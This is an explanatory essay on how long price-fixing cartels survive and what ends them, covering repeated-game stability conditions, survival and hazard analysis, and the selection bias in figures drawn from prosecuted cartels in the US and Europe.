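# How long cartels last and what ends them

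## What is a cartel, and when has one ended?

A cartel is an explicit agreement among competing private firms to fix prices, limit output or divide customers or territories. The firms stop undercutting one another and share a profit closer to what a monopolist would earn. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) describes a cartel between the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's, which agreed in the 1990s on a schedule of sellers' commissions and on refusing to negotiate it. American and European law now forbids virtually all such agreements, but bans outside the United States are fairly recent. For much of the twentieth century, firms in many countries signed cartel contracts openly.

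For decades, economists have been interested in how long cartels last, partly because the answer affects how hard governments need to work to break them up. People now ask the same questions about AI developers, because a pact among rival laboratories to slow down or hold back would also require each one to keep a promise it could gain by breaking.

Much of the cross-industry evidence comes from Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, two economists at the University of Michigan. Their survey *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) covers research on both legal and illegal cartels. It excludes state-run bodies such as OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. A model based on profit alone fits these bodies badly, because governments also want economic stability at home and influence abroad. Governments also have means of enforcement that private firms lack. The survey also excludes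 tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without making an agreement.

### Three problems for every cartel

Levenstein and Suslow name three problems that a new cartel faces at once: agreeing on terms, preventing cheating and keeping outsiders out.

Cartel members usually have to agree on more than a price. The cartel in electrical and mechanical carbon products, one of about 20 whose European case files Harrington read, sold so many varieties that it needed a pricing formula. The formula started from the volume and type of carbon in a part, added charges for each screw, spring or groove, and multiplied the total by one coefficient for the buyer's currency and another for the size of the order. Cartels also have to divide the sales. Many of them froze market shares at the levels of the one to three years before the agreement, which avoided an argument over how much each member deserved.

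Cheating means selling more, or more cheaply, than the agreement allows while pretending to keep it. A member can cheat without cutting its price. The makers of graphite electrodes, large carbon columns used in steel furnaces, had agreed to charge 10 per cent above the standard price for a 28-inch electrode and 40 per cent above it for a 30-inch one. Showa Denko, a member, then brought out a 28.75-inch model at the 28-inch price. The two market leaders demanded that it charge the 30-inch price or withdraw the product, and Showa Denko withdrew it.

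A cartel's high prices attract outsiders, whose arrival cuts into its profits. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003) that entry also makes cheating harder to prevent. Members keep to the agreement because they would lose future profit if it collapsed. If newcomers are going to wipe out that profit anyway, members have little to lose by cheating now.

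### When keeping the agreement pays

Ivaldi and colleagues set out the standard condition under which firms will keep to a high price. They wrote about tacit collusion, but the same condition applies to an illegal cartel because its members cannot ask a court to enforce their agreement.

Suppose n firms sell an identical product at the same unit cost. They set prices every period, with no known last period, and everyone sees every price. At the agreed price they earn a joint profit of Π per period and split it equally. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one euro received next period. If the interest rate is R per period, δ = 1/(1 + R). A patient firm has a δ close to 1.

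A firm that keeps the agreement earns its share in every period:

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / [n(1 − δ)]

A firm that shaves its price just below the others' takes the whole market, and so the whole of Π, for one period. The others then drop their prices to cost and nobody earns anything above cost again. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

Π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ Π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

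| Firms | Each firm's share | Lowest δ at which agreement can hold | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 11% |

The size of the market does not affect whether the condition holds, but the number of firms does. In a cartel of ten equal firms, each gets a tenth of the profit, so it has little to lose from a price war and could win the customers of nine rivals by starting one.

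The thresholds are easier to meet when a "period" is short. In practice, a period is the time rivals need to notice a price cut and respond to it. Ten firms that can do this within a month could sustain their agreement at any interest rate up to 11 per cent a month, which is more than 250 per cent a year. If they need a year, the limit is 11 per cent a year, which is about the return many businesses expect on their capital. On this model, a cartel's prospects depend heavily on how fast its members find out about cheating.

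The model is of little help in predicting how long a cartel will last. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a statistical study of 81 international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) observe that a simple reading of the model allows only for markets where collusion cannot work and markets where it may go on forever. A cartel might last six years and then end because an unexpected shock breaks the condition for collusion, or because its members lack the perfect information that the model assumes.

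### Stigler's claim

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964), the paper that shaped most later work, is about poor information. Stigler assumed that any member who can break the agreement secretly will earn more by doing so than by keeping it, so a cartel's main task is to detect cheating.

Secret discounts are easy to detect when a firm offers them to many customers. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival hears of any one discount. A firm that offers the discount to 100 customers runs a 63 per cent risk that some rival learns of it, and with 1,000 customers discovery is almost certain. So a sensible cheat offers discounts only to a few large buyers, and its rivals have to infer the cheating from the business they lose. But firms also lose customers through bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares them to a gambler who expects to lose 15 rounds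 of dice in 50 and loses 20, which might be chance. Losing 400 in 1,000 would not be, but by then the gambler has already lost many rounds.

Many economists concluded from this that cartels are doomed because members give in to the temptation to cheat by secretly cutting prices. If so, cartels should be short-lived, and cheating should be the usual reason they end. Later researchers compared this claim with their data.

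The doctrine that bears Stigler's name is stronger than what he wrote. He noted that the literature was full of conspiracies ruined by secret price-cutting, but he called it biased because conspiracies that keep price-cutting under control are less likely to be reported or detected. He also thought that members would have no incentive to cheat if a cartel fixed market shares, inspected output, and used payments between members to correct any departures.

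### Why the end is hard to date

Testing the claim requires knowing when each cartel ended, and often nobody quite does.

Some agreements remain formally in force after they have stopped having any effect. A British government survey cited by Levenstein and Suslow found that members of some industries carried out their agreements only in part or not at all. A researcher who relies on the date of formal dissolution will overstate how long such cartels lasted.

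Price wars are also hard for outsiders to interpret. Falling prices may mean that the cartel has collapsed, or they may be how a working cartel punishes its members to keep them in line, as the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter argued.

Some industries form a new cartel after an earlier one ends. Steel producers had one agreement that began in 1926 and lasted four years, one from 1930 that lasted six months, one from 1931 that lasted about two months and one from 1933 that lasted six years. These can be counted as four cartels that lasted about two years and eight months on average, or as one cartel that lasted thirteen years with interruptions. To avoid this ambiguity, it helps to speak of episodes, meaning unbroken periods of agreement, of which the same firms may have several.

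Court records do not settle when a cartel began or ended. In most recent American cases, the government and the defendants agree on the cartel's dates privately in a plea bargain, and the dates always form one continuous period. American authorities dated the graphite electrodes cartel from July 1992 to June 1997, while European authorities dated it from May 1992 to 1996 or 1998, depending on the company.

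A cartel's members sometimes disagree about whether it has ended. The European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003) announced penalties for producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in making plastics and rubber. The Commission dated the cartel from 1971 to the end of 1999 and called it the longest-lasting it had ever uncovered. The founders were Akzo, Peroxid Chemie and Luperox, which Atochem later took over. All three companies agreed that there had been trouble around 1992, but they disagreed about whether it had ended the cartel.

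Akzo told the European Commission that it had pulled out of the cartel after a board member insisted on compliance with competition law, and that a new agreement began in late 1992 or early 1993. It first dated its exit to a meeting in March 1992, and later to October 1991. Peroxid Chemie also described two separate cartels. As evidence it cited its own price figures, which showed falls of 15 per cent for one group of products and 12 per cent for another, in some cases down to the cost of production. Atochem said that only the top-level meetings had stopped, and that lower-level staff went on meeting and exchanging data. It suspected that Akzo wanted a pause in which to sell above its quota and then bargain for a bigger one. Atochem produced handwritten notes of meetings in June and October 1992. Peroxid Chemie, which had denied that any meetings took place in that period, then conceded the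 one in October.

The European Commission sided with Atochem. Throughout the dispute, the firms kept their contract with AC Treuhand, the Swiss consultancy that organised their meetings, and continued to send it data. They did not break off those contacts until 1999. The Commission attributed the price collapse to a power struggle inside the cartel, takeovers of competitors and the state of the economy, and found no sign that the firms wanted to return to free competition.

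The firms' testimony needs some discounting, because the length of an infringement affects the fine and Peroxid Chemie therefore had a reason to prefer a shorter one. But Akzo had full immunity and no fine to reduce, and Atochem's account went against its own interest. The evidence supports either answer, depending on what one wants to measure. The organisation clearly survived 1992, but it is much more doubtful that customers were still paying a cartel price that year. The choice affects the statistics considerably, because it turns one cartel of 29 years into two, of nearly 21 and nearly 7.

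Levenstein and Suslow use this dispute to illustrate the difficulty, and they adopt a practical rule. They date a cartel's start to the first known agreement between any two members, and its end to when the members give up trying to sustain collusion. They admit that this rule measures "the formal breakup of an informal institution" and cannot distinguish a cartel that still works from one whose members only continue to meet.

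### How researchers measure survival

Even when researchers agree on the dates, averaging cartel lifetimes can mislead, because some ends are never observed and others have causes largely unrelated to the cartel agreement. An invented example shows how researchers handle this. Ten cartels start on the same day, and a historian follows them for four years.

The example uses two of Levenstein and Suslow's labels. An antitrust death is an end that the authorities force without any member coming forward. A natural death is any other end, including one caused by cheating, outside competition or a member's confession in return for leniency (immunity or a lighter penalty).

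| Year | Alive at start | Natural deaths | Antitrust deaths | Records stop | Annual risk of ending | Share surviving the year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/10 = 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/8 = 25% | 60% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/6 = 17% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 = 33% | 33% |

The annual risk of ending, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance that a cartel operating at the start of a year ends during that year. The last column shows the chance that a cartel survives through each year, found by multiplying together the chances of surviving that year and every earlier one. A plot of that column is the survival curve.

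The two cartels whose records stop at the end of year 3 are censored, meaning that they were still operating when the records stopped and we don't know when they ended. If we counted them as having ended then, 2 of the 10 cartels would survive, or 20 per cent. If we excluded them entirely, 2 of 8 would survive, or 25 per cent. The table includes them for the three years on record and drops them afterwards, which gives a survival rate of 33 per cent.

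A cartel's natural end and its breakup by antitrust authorities are competing risks, because whichever happens first rules out the other. In year 2, the risk of each is 1 in 8. To study natural endings alone, Levenstein and Suslow treat a cartel broken up by the authorities as censored from that moment, because it might otherwise have continued. This works if those cartels were about as likely to end naturally as the rest. If the authorities mostly catch cartels that are already falling apart, the estimated risk of a natural end will be too low.

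The hazard ratio is the factor by which a feature of a cartel multiplies its annual risk of ending. The usual model assumes that this factor stays the same as the cartel ages. If the annual risk is a constant 20 per cent, about 33 cartels in 100 survive five years. A feature with a hazard ratio of 0.5 cuts the risk to 10 per cent, so about 59 survive that long. A ratio of 2 raises the risk to 40 per cent, and about 8 survive.

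## How long do cartels last?

Economists mostly estimate that cartels last between five and eight years on average. Connor (2011), in *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, calls this a rule of thumb that has changed little in a century or more, and adds that some of the data behind it are old. Individual estimates range from under four years to fourteen. Much of the difference comes from which cartels the researchers could find and how they counted them.

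Legal cartels left contracts and public records. Paul Eckbo (1976) and James Griffin (1989) collected data on international cartels going back to the nineteenth century. Suslow's *Cartel contract duration* (2005) examined formal contracts from the years between the world wars. Dick's *When Are Cartels Stable Contracts?* (1996) studied associations of American exporters, which the Webb-Pomerene Act exempted from antitrust law. Alexis Jacquemin and colleagues (1981) studied Japanese export cartels.

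Researchers who study illegal cartels depend on prosecutions for data. Richard Posner (1970) and Joseph Gallo and colleagues (2000) used cases brought by the US Department of Justice. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015) used the department's cases from a longer and more recent period. Hellwig and Hüschelrath's *Cartel Cases and the Cartel Enforcement Process in the European Union 2001-2015* (2016) covered European Commission decisions, and Polemis's *Are Cartels Forever?* (2024) drew on a worldwide OECD database.

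| Study | Cartels covered | Number | Mean life (years) | Spread (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo | International, 1819–1964 (two samples) | 23; 29 | 3.8; 4.6 | SD 2.4; 4.7 |
| Griffin | International, 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 | SD 6.3, range 1–29 |
| Suslow | International contracts, 1920–39 | 71 | 8.3 | SD 6.2 |
| Dick | US export associations, 1918–65 | 125 | median 5.3 | – |
| Jacquemin and colleagues | Japanese export cartels, 1967–72 | 40 | 10 | range 1–19 |
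| Posner | US prosecutions, 1890–1969 | 989 cases | 7.5 (1950–69 only) | – |
| Gallo and colleagues | US prosecutions, 1955–97 | 688 cases | 5.4 | – |
| Levenstein and Suslow | International, prosecuted in the 1990s | 42 | 5.4 | SD 4.7 |
| Levenstein and Suslow | International, convicted since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 | median 7, SD 5.8, range 1–29 |
| Levenstein and Suslow | US prosecutions, 1961–2013 | 490 | 6.2 | median 5, range 1–41 |
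| Hellwig and Hüschelrath | European Commission decisions, 2001–15 | 113 | 7.3 | range 0.2–35 |
| Polemis | About 50 countries, 2012–21 | 180 | 6.3 | median 5, SD 4.9, range 0.1–28 |
| Levenstein and Suslow | Case studies of 19 industries | 50 episodes | 14 | median 6, SD 19.6 |

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely lifetimes vary around the mean. They vary a great deal in every sample for which the table gives an SD. The shortest and longest cartels in Griffin's sample lasted one year and 29 years, and both were in wheat.

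Some of the variation between samples reflects real differences between cartels. Japanese export cartels had the active support of their government, and Levenstein and Suslow take these cartels' average duration of ten years as a sign that they worked. Other variation comes from which cartels are counted. Eckbo's data include an iodine cartel that lasted 61 years, which Levenstein and Suslow left out of their 2006 survey because Eckbo's own averages can be reproduced only without it. Including it would raise the combined average of his two samples from a little over four years to 5.3, the figure they gave for Eckbo in 2010.

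In the case studies, a few long-lived cartels raise the average even more. The mean duration of fourteen years is far above any other, but the median of six is ordinary. The median is the better guide because diamonds and ocean shipping supply only five of the fifty episodes but nearly two-fifths of all the years. One diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that scholars tend to write about industries with a long or colourful history of cartels.

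The average also depends on when the authorities catch the cartels. Levenstein and Suslow's average for international cartels rose from 5.4 to 8.1 years when they expanded their sample from 42 to 81 cartels, and those that ended after 1998 had lasted longer than those that ended between 1995 and 1998. Hellwig and Hüschelrath report that cartels detected in Europe had lasted an average of 72 months in 2001–05, 112 months in 2006–10 and 51 months in 2011–15. They see the recent drop as a sign of successful policy. But their data include only cases the Commission had decided by the end of 2015, and cases against long, complicated cartels may well take longer to decide, so some of those detected in 2011–15 may be missing.

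Cartels that raise prices seem to last longer, but a long life does not prove that a cartel raised prices. Eckbo called a cartel efficient if it could raise its price to 200 per cent above the unit cost of production and distribution. In his larger sample, efficient cartels lasted eight years on average and the others 2.7 years. Higher profits could give members more reason to keep a cartel going, or a cartel that lasts could have more time to raise prices.

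### Cartels cut short by war

Suslow's interwar sample shows how much censoring can matter. It contains 71 episodes in 45 industries. Of these, 28 ended before the Second World War, after an average of 3.7 years. The other 43 were still in force when the war interrupted them. The average for all 71, counting those 43 only up to the war, is 8.3 years, so the 43 had already lasted an average of about eleven years.

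Neither figure is the true average life, because the first drops the censored cartels and the second counts them as having ended when the war began. A better approach is to divide the number of endings by the total years in which a cartel could have ended. The 71 episodes add up to about 589 cartel-years, so 28 endings make an annual risk of about 4.8 per cent. If the risk stayed at that level, the average cartel would last about 21 years. This extrapolates beyond the twenty-year period, but it shows how misleading 3.7 years is.

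In their 2006 survey, Levenstein and Suslow used the lower figure and suggested that it was low because Suslow dated endings strictly. She looked for a specific event that ended or restructured the contract, such as the exit of a key member, rather than relying on formal dates. They inferred that other studies overstate how long cartels last. This comparison gives the inference little support, though it may be right. The same strict dating produces an average of 8.3 years once the interrupted cartels are included, so most of the gap comes from censoring.

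Samples of prosecuted cartels have the same problem, because investigators cut some cartels short, as the war did. Of the 113 European cartels that Hellwig and Hüschelrath counted, 56 had already ended when the European Commission detected them, and these had lasted 77 months on average. The other 57 were still running and had lasted an average of 97 months by then, which is only a minimum for how long they would have lasted undetected.

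### Three studies with detailed records

For three of the samples, researchers recorded enough about each cartel to investigate what made it last.

The 81 cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample all had members from more than one country, and all ended in a conviction in the United States, the European Union or both. American authorities alone prosecuted 19, European authorities alone prosecuted 41, and both prosecuted the other 21. Forty per cent were in chemicals, especially food additives, and none sold final consumer goods. The average cartel had 7.4 members. In the 57 cases with adequate data, the four largest firms held about 75 per cent of the market on average.

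The study has one record for each cartel-year, so a cartel that ran for six years has six records, each showing whether the cartel ended that year. There are 654 records for the 81 cartels. Because the records are yearly, Levenstein and Suslow could match each one with the interest rates, exchange rates and company accounts of the time.

The records show whether a cartel ever had a particular internal arrangement, but not when it began. One such arrangement is a compensation scheme, in which members who sell more than their share make up the difference to those who sell less. A scheme introduced in a cartel's eighth year is therefore counted as if it had existed from the first. Because only cartels that reach their eighth year can introduce a scheme that late, this coding could make compensation schemes seem to prolong cartels more than they do.

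For their American study, Levenstein and Suslow reviewed more than 1,300 reports of cases under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. They identified 524 cartels that the government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and could date 490 of them. The 524 included 195 bid-rigging cartels, whose members agree in advance who will win a tender. Reports of bid-rigging cases often name a single auction and give no dates for the wider conspiracy, so they excluded bid-rigging cartels from their analysis of what ends cartels. The recorded lives of the two groups were almost identical, however, at 6.2 years for bid-rigging cartels and 6.1 for the rest.

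Gaps in the data reduced the sample further, to 247 cartels with an average life of 5.6 years and a total of 1,392 cartel-years. Four-fifths of these cartels were in manufacturing, and half had four members or fewer. Many of the American cartels were small firms in local markets, which makes the study a useful check on conclusions drawn from multinational chemical companies. But most of the firms were privately owned and published no accounts, so Levenstein and Suslow had to use figures for listed companies in the same industry instead. They also had no information about how the authorities found each cartel or why it ended, so they could not distinguish cartels that collapsed from those that investigators broke up.

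Polemis used quantile regression to analyse 180 cases from the OECD database, which covers cartels that have faced a decision by a competition authority or paid private damages since 2012. Just over half of the 180 cases involved bid-rigging. Ordinary regression estimates how a feature of a cartel, such as the number of members, changes its average duration. Quantile regression makes separate estimates for different parts of the distribution, so it can detect a feature that shortens the duration of short-lived cartels and lengthens that of long-lived ones. This suits data in which many cartels end early and a few last for decades.

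The OECD data do not consistently show which cases began with a confession under a leniency programme. Polemis uses a simple time trend as a crude substitute, assuming that confessions became more common over the period. The study also has only one duration for each cartel and no yearly records, so it cannot show whether a cartel ended soon after its circumstances changed.

### The annual risk of ending

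The 81 international cartels had 81 endings in 654 cartel-years, which gives an estimated 12.4 per cent risk of ending in any one year. The same calculation gives 17.7 per cent for the 247 American cartels and about 16 per cent for Polemis's 180. These rates count all endings, including those forced by the authorities.

If the risk stayed at 12.4 per cent throughout a cartel's life, the share surviving t years would be (1 − 0.124)^t. That comes to 52 per cent after five years and 27 per cent after ten. The actual cartels look different:

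| Length of life | Expected at a constant 12.4% | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Under five years | 48% | 30% |
| Five to ten years | 25% | 47% |
| Over ten years | 27% | 23% |

Fewer cartels ended early than would be expected if the risk of ending were constant, and far more ended between their fifth and tenth years. The other two samples show signs of the same pattern. When the risk is constant, the median life is roughly 70 per cent of the mean, because a few very long lives pull the mean up. In the three samples, the median is between 80 and 89 per cent of the mean.

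One explanation is that short-lived cartels are under-represented, since the authorities may never notice an agreement that collapses within months. Another is that the risk really rises with age. Of the international cartels that reached five years, only a third passed ten, which implies a risk of about 20 per cent a year over that period, compared with about 7 per cent over the first five years.

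Suppose the first explanation is enough by itself, and the true risk is 20 per cent at every age. About two-thirds of all cartels would then end within five years. The sample has about 57 cartels that lasted at least that long, so it should have about 116 that did not, but it has only about 24. The authorities would have to have missed nearly four-fifths of the short-lived cartels, or about three-fifths if cartels that lasted exactly five years are counted differently. That is not absurd for secret agreements, so the figures are compatible with a constant risk and many missing cartels, a rising risk, or some of both.

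### Two humps, and whether cartels grow safer with age

In 2006, Levenstein and Suslow described the distribution of cartel lifetimes as having two peaks. Many of their 42 international cartels lasted only one year, about twice as many lasted between four and six years, and some lasted much longer. The cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, fixed prices only from January to November 1990. The cartel in sorbates, a group of food preservatives, ran from 1979 to 1997. A natural interpretation is that some cartels never manage to agree on terms, prevent cheating and keep outsiders out, while others do so for years.

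The evidence for the second hump is fairly weak. It spans three years, the fourth to the sixth, while the first hump spans only one, so fewer cartels ended per year on average in the second hump than in the first. It stands out only because of the dip between the two, which could easily be chance in a sample of 42. The first hump is also smaller in the larger international sample, where just under 10 per cent of cartels lasted two years or less. It is clearer in other data, as many of the American cartels lasted only a year or two and Polemis found a cluster at the same ages.

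If there really are two humps, the risk of a cartel ending must fall after the first year and later rise again. If 100 cartels faced a constant risk of 20 per cent a year, the number ending would fall steadily, from 20 in the first year to 16, 13, 10 and 8 in the next four. For more cartels to end in the fifth year than in the third, the risk must have risen in between.

The direct evidence on age is mixed. Levenstein and Suslow report that the survival curve for their 81 cartels drops sharply in the first several years and then flattens. A survival curve flattens even when the risk is constant, because fewer cartels remain to end, so this shape does not show that cartels that get through the early years are safer. With a constant risk of 20 per cent a year, 20 cartels out of 100 end in the first year and only about two in the eleventh. As shown above, the percentages for this sample imply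 that the risk rises after five years.

Dick found that American export cartels "usually grew less stable with age". These cartels were legal and publicly known, so fewer short-lived ones should be missing from the data. However, their risk of ending did not visibly rise in the early years. In figures from Dick's study quoted by Levenstein and Suslow, the average cartel had a 51.7 per cent chance of surviving to year five and a 45.8 per cent chance of surviving to year six. A cartel that reached year five therefore had about an 11 per cent risk of ending within the next year, slightly below the average annual risk of about 12 per cent up to then. The decline in stability must come later, or become visible only after allowing for other differences between the cartels.

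A cartel may become more or less stable as it ages. Levenstein and Suslow observe that members sometimes have fewer disputes over terms as they learn to run their organisation. But outsiders also have more time to respond to the high prices.

When a group mixes different kinds of cartel, its average risk of ending can also fall over time even if no individual cartel becomes safer. Suppose 50 fragile cartels each have a 40 per cent risk of ending in any year, and 50 robust ones each have a 5 per cent risk. The risk for the whole group is 22.5 per cent in the first year. After five years, about four fragile cartels and 39 robust ones are left, and the group's risk has fallen to about 8 per cent. A falling risk in real data may therefore mean only that the fragile cartels have ended.

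It is also unclear whether an industry gets better at running cartels with practice. Copper producers had five cartel episodes between 1888 and the 1980s, which lasted two, four, six, four and 19 years. Levenstein and Suslow see a pattern of learning, although the fourth episode does not fit it. They find no obvious pattern in sugar. Dick, by contrast, found that export cartels were less stable in industries with a long and recent history of forming them.

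### Is that a long time?

A cartel can do serious damage in five years. The graphite electrodes cartel lasted about that long, and American and European authorities fined its members more than $600 million in total.

Levenstein and Suslow compare cartels with new firms, using figures from a survey by the economist Paul Geroski. Among firms that entered American markets between 1963 and 1982, 61.5 per cent had left within five years and 79.6 per cent within ten. Of the 81 international cartels, 30 per cent ended in under five years and 77 per cent within ten. These cartels were thus much more likely than the new firms to last five years, but only slightly more likely to last ten.

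The annual risk of ending also seems to fall with age for new firms and rise for cartels. The figures for new firms imply a risk of about 17 per cent a year over the first five years and 12 per cent over the next five, while the risk for the cartels goes from about 7 per cent to about 20. The comparison makes young cartels look more durable than they are, because Geroski's figures include firms that failed almost at once and the cartel data probably leave out many agreements that did the same. Even so, these lifetimes are hard to reconcile with the view that cartels are doomed from the start. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that cartels are imperfectly stable, but perhaps not dramatically less stable than other organisations in a changing market.

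## How far can figures from caught cartels be trusted?

Most of these lifetimes come from cartels that the authorities caught. Someone had to notice each one, investigators had to gather enough evidence for a conviction, and a court or a settlement had to give it dates. If the cartels that get through this process differ systematically from the rest, their average lifetime is a misleading guide to how long the others last, an error called selection bias.

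Attempts that collapse at once are the least likely to appear in these figures. Rivals who meet but fail to agree leave few documents and no price rise for customers to complain about. A few such cases do surface. The aluminium phosphide cartel of 1990 collapsed within the year because a major producer refused to help raise prices, and it still ended in a conviction. But when Levenstein and Suslow compiled their case studies of 19 industries, they found early attempts that they could not date or count because the attempts had never really got going or had left almost no record.

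Well-hidden cartels are also missing from the data, and some may have lasted for decades. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) suggests that industrial buyers are more likely to detect collusion than shoppers are. That may be why none of the 81 international cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample sold final consumer goods, though cartels in consumer goods may simply be rare.

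Official dates are often settled in plea bargains, and the recorded start is probably later than the true one, which makes the recorded duration too short. The recorded reason a cartel ended can also be wrong. If a customer complains and the firms stop colluding before a formal investigation opens, a cartel that ended because it was discovered will seem to have collapsed by itself.

Economists disagreed about whether leaving out undetected cartels makes the average duration too high or too low. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, suggested that uncaught conspiracies typically last at least as long as caught ones, which would make the published averages too low. Levenstein and Suslow thought their own average was probably too high, because very short-lived cartels escape notice.

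### A model of birth, death and discovery

Harrington and Wei built a model to work out when each side is right. It leaves aside errors in the dates and looks only at which cartels the authorities find. New cartels form at a constant rate, and each active cartel faces three probabilities, which stay the same as it ages:

- λ is the chance that it collapses during the year.
- ρ is the chance that the authorities discover and convict it during the year, if it has not collapsed. Discovery ends the cartel.
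- β is the chance that the authorities discover it just after it has collapsed.

A cartel can collapse without being discovered, collapse and then be discovered, or end because the authorities discover it while it is active. Discovery may be more likely after a collapse (β) than while the cartel is active (ρ), because members of a collapsed cartel have no future profits to lose by confessing.

A cartel survives any given year with probability (1 − λ)(1 − ρ), so its annual risk of ending is λ + ρ − λρ and its average life is 1/(λ + ρ − λρ) years.

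Suppose that all cartels face the same probabilities, and that λ, ρ and β are each 10 per cent. A group of 1,000 new cartels would then develop like this:

| Year | Active at start | End during the year | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 190 | 100 |
| 2 | 810 | 154 | 81 |
| 3 | 656 | 125 | 66 |

Every year, the authorities discover about 53 per cent of the cartels that end. The discovered cartels therefore have the same mix of lifetimes as the whole group, and both average 5.3 years. Discovery shortens the average life of all cartels, because many of those discovered would otherwise have continued. But the recorded lives of discovered cartels are their true lives, since they ended when the authorities found them.

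Bias appears when cartels differ from one another. Here are two invented populations, each with 100 cartels of one kind and 100 of another, and with β equal to ρ:

| Population | Kind of cartel | λ | ρ | Average life (years) | Number caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fragile | 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 22 |
| A | Robust | 5% | 10% | 6.9 | 69 |
| B | Exposed | 10% | 30% | 2.7 | 81 |
| B | Well hidden | 10% | 5% | 6.9 | 34 |

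In population A, cartels differ only in how easily they collapse. Most fragile ones collapse before anyone finds them, while the authorities have many more years to find the robust ones. The average life is 4.5 years for all cartels but 5.8 for caught ones, so the published figure would be too high. In population B, cartels differ only in how easily the authorities find them. The easily found ones have short lives and dominate the caught sample. The average life is 4.8 years for all cartels but 4.0 for caught ones, so the published figure would be too low.

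Levenstein and Suslow's worry applies to population A, and Bryant and Eckard's applies to population B. Real cartels presumably differ in both ways, so the two biases partly cancel out. Both biases would disappear if every collapsed cartel were discovered (β = 1), because the caught sample would then include all cartels that had ended.

European data provide a rough test of whether some cartels collapse more easily than others. If all cartels faced the same probabilities of collapse and discovery, those found after collapsing would have lasted as long, on average, as those found while active. In Hellwig and Hüschelrath's sample, those found after collapsing lasted 20 months less on average. This is consistent with some cartels being more fragile, since fragile cartels are more likely to collapse before discovery. But each group has fewer than 60 cartels and lifetimes vary widely, so the gap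 could be due to chance.

### How large is the bias?

Harrington and Wei calculated how far the average life of caught cartels would differ from the true average under 81 combinations of assumptions, in which the average collapse and discovery rates each ranged from 5 to 15 per cent. The average for caught cartels was usually within 20 per cent of the true one. It was about 34 per cent too high in the worst case, where collapse rates were high and varied widely while discovery rates were low and nearly uniform. Results were similar when they assumed that fragile cartels were also easier to discover, as may be true of cartels with many members.

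Harrington and Wei then fitted the model to 224 American price-fixing cartels that began between 1960 and 1985. The authorities had discovered almost all of them before the US leniency programme changed in 1993. These cartels lasted 5.8 years on average. Harrington and Wei began with a wide range of possible collapse and discovery rates, and gave more weight to those that made the observed lifetimes more likely. They concluded that the average for caught cartels could be as much as 10 per cent too high or 15 per cent too low, so the true average would lie between 5.3 and 6.8 years. They estimated that a cartel had a 17 per cent chance of ending each year, through collapse or discovery.

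Harrington told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's online magazine, that he had expected more bias. The result is reassuring, but it depends on assumptions that the data cannot fully test. The lifetimes of caught cartels contain no direct information about cartels that nobody could have caught. Harrington and Wei fill this gap by assuming that collapse and discovery rates follow smooth curves of a particular mathematical family. They also excluded curves that gave real weight to the very cartels a sceptic would worry about, those with almost no risk of either collapse or discovery, because the average life would then be infinite.

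The model also assumes that a cartel's risks do not change with age, which would make one year the most common lifetime. Harrington and Wei had two measures of duration and used the one that fitted the model better, because on the other the most common lifetime was well above a year. The 81 international cartels also had far fewer early endings than a constant risk would produce. If investigators need several years to build a case, they will miss more young cartels than the model allows for, and the true average lifetime will be lower than the bounds suggest.

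### The yearly chance of getting caught

Bryant and Eckard estimated from 184 American convictions between 1961 and 1988 that a price-fixing conspiracy had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of being indicted in any year. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied the same method to European Commission convictions since 1969 and got 12.9 to 13.3 per cent. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, estimated 10.7 per cent for Spain.

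These figures are often called detection rates, but they measure something else. Bryant and Eckard's method assumes that a cartel ends only when the authorities detect it. It starts from how long caught cartels lasted and works out what annual risk of ending would produce those lifetimes. In reality, some of that risk comes from collapse, and lifetimes alone cannot show how much. All three examples below have an annual risk of ending of 15 per cent and an average life of 6.7 years:

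| Yearly chance of discovery (ρ) | Yearly chance of collapse (λ) | Share of cartels ever caught |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1% | 93% |
| 7.5% | 8% | 50% |
| 1% | 14% | 7% |

A researcher who knew only how long the caught cartels lasted could not tell these cases apart. The 15 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the annual chance of discovery, and would be exact only if cartels never collapsed. It also does not show how many cartels escape. Harrington and Wei found published work that mistook such figures for the actual chance of discovery or for the share of all cartels caught. One law article reported that the United States detects only 13 to 17 per cent of its cartels, when that range was an annual rate. A brief to an American appeals court cited the same research as evidence that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Harrington admits that he had misread the estimates himself.

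The mistake matters because governments need to know the chance of detection to set fines. García-Verdugo and colleagues cite a rule that a fine deters a cartel if it is at least the yearly illegal profit divided by the yearly chance of detection. Under this rule, the fine must be about seven times the yearly profit if the chance is 15 per cent, and 20 times if it is 5 per cent.

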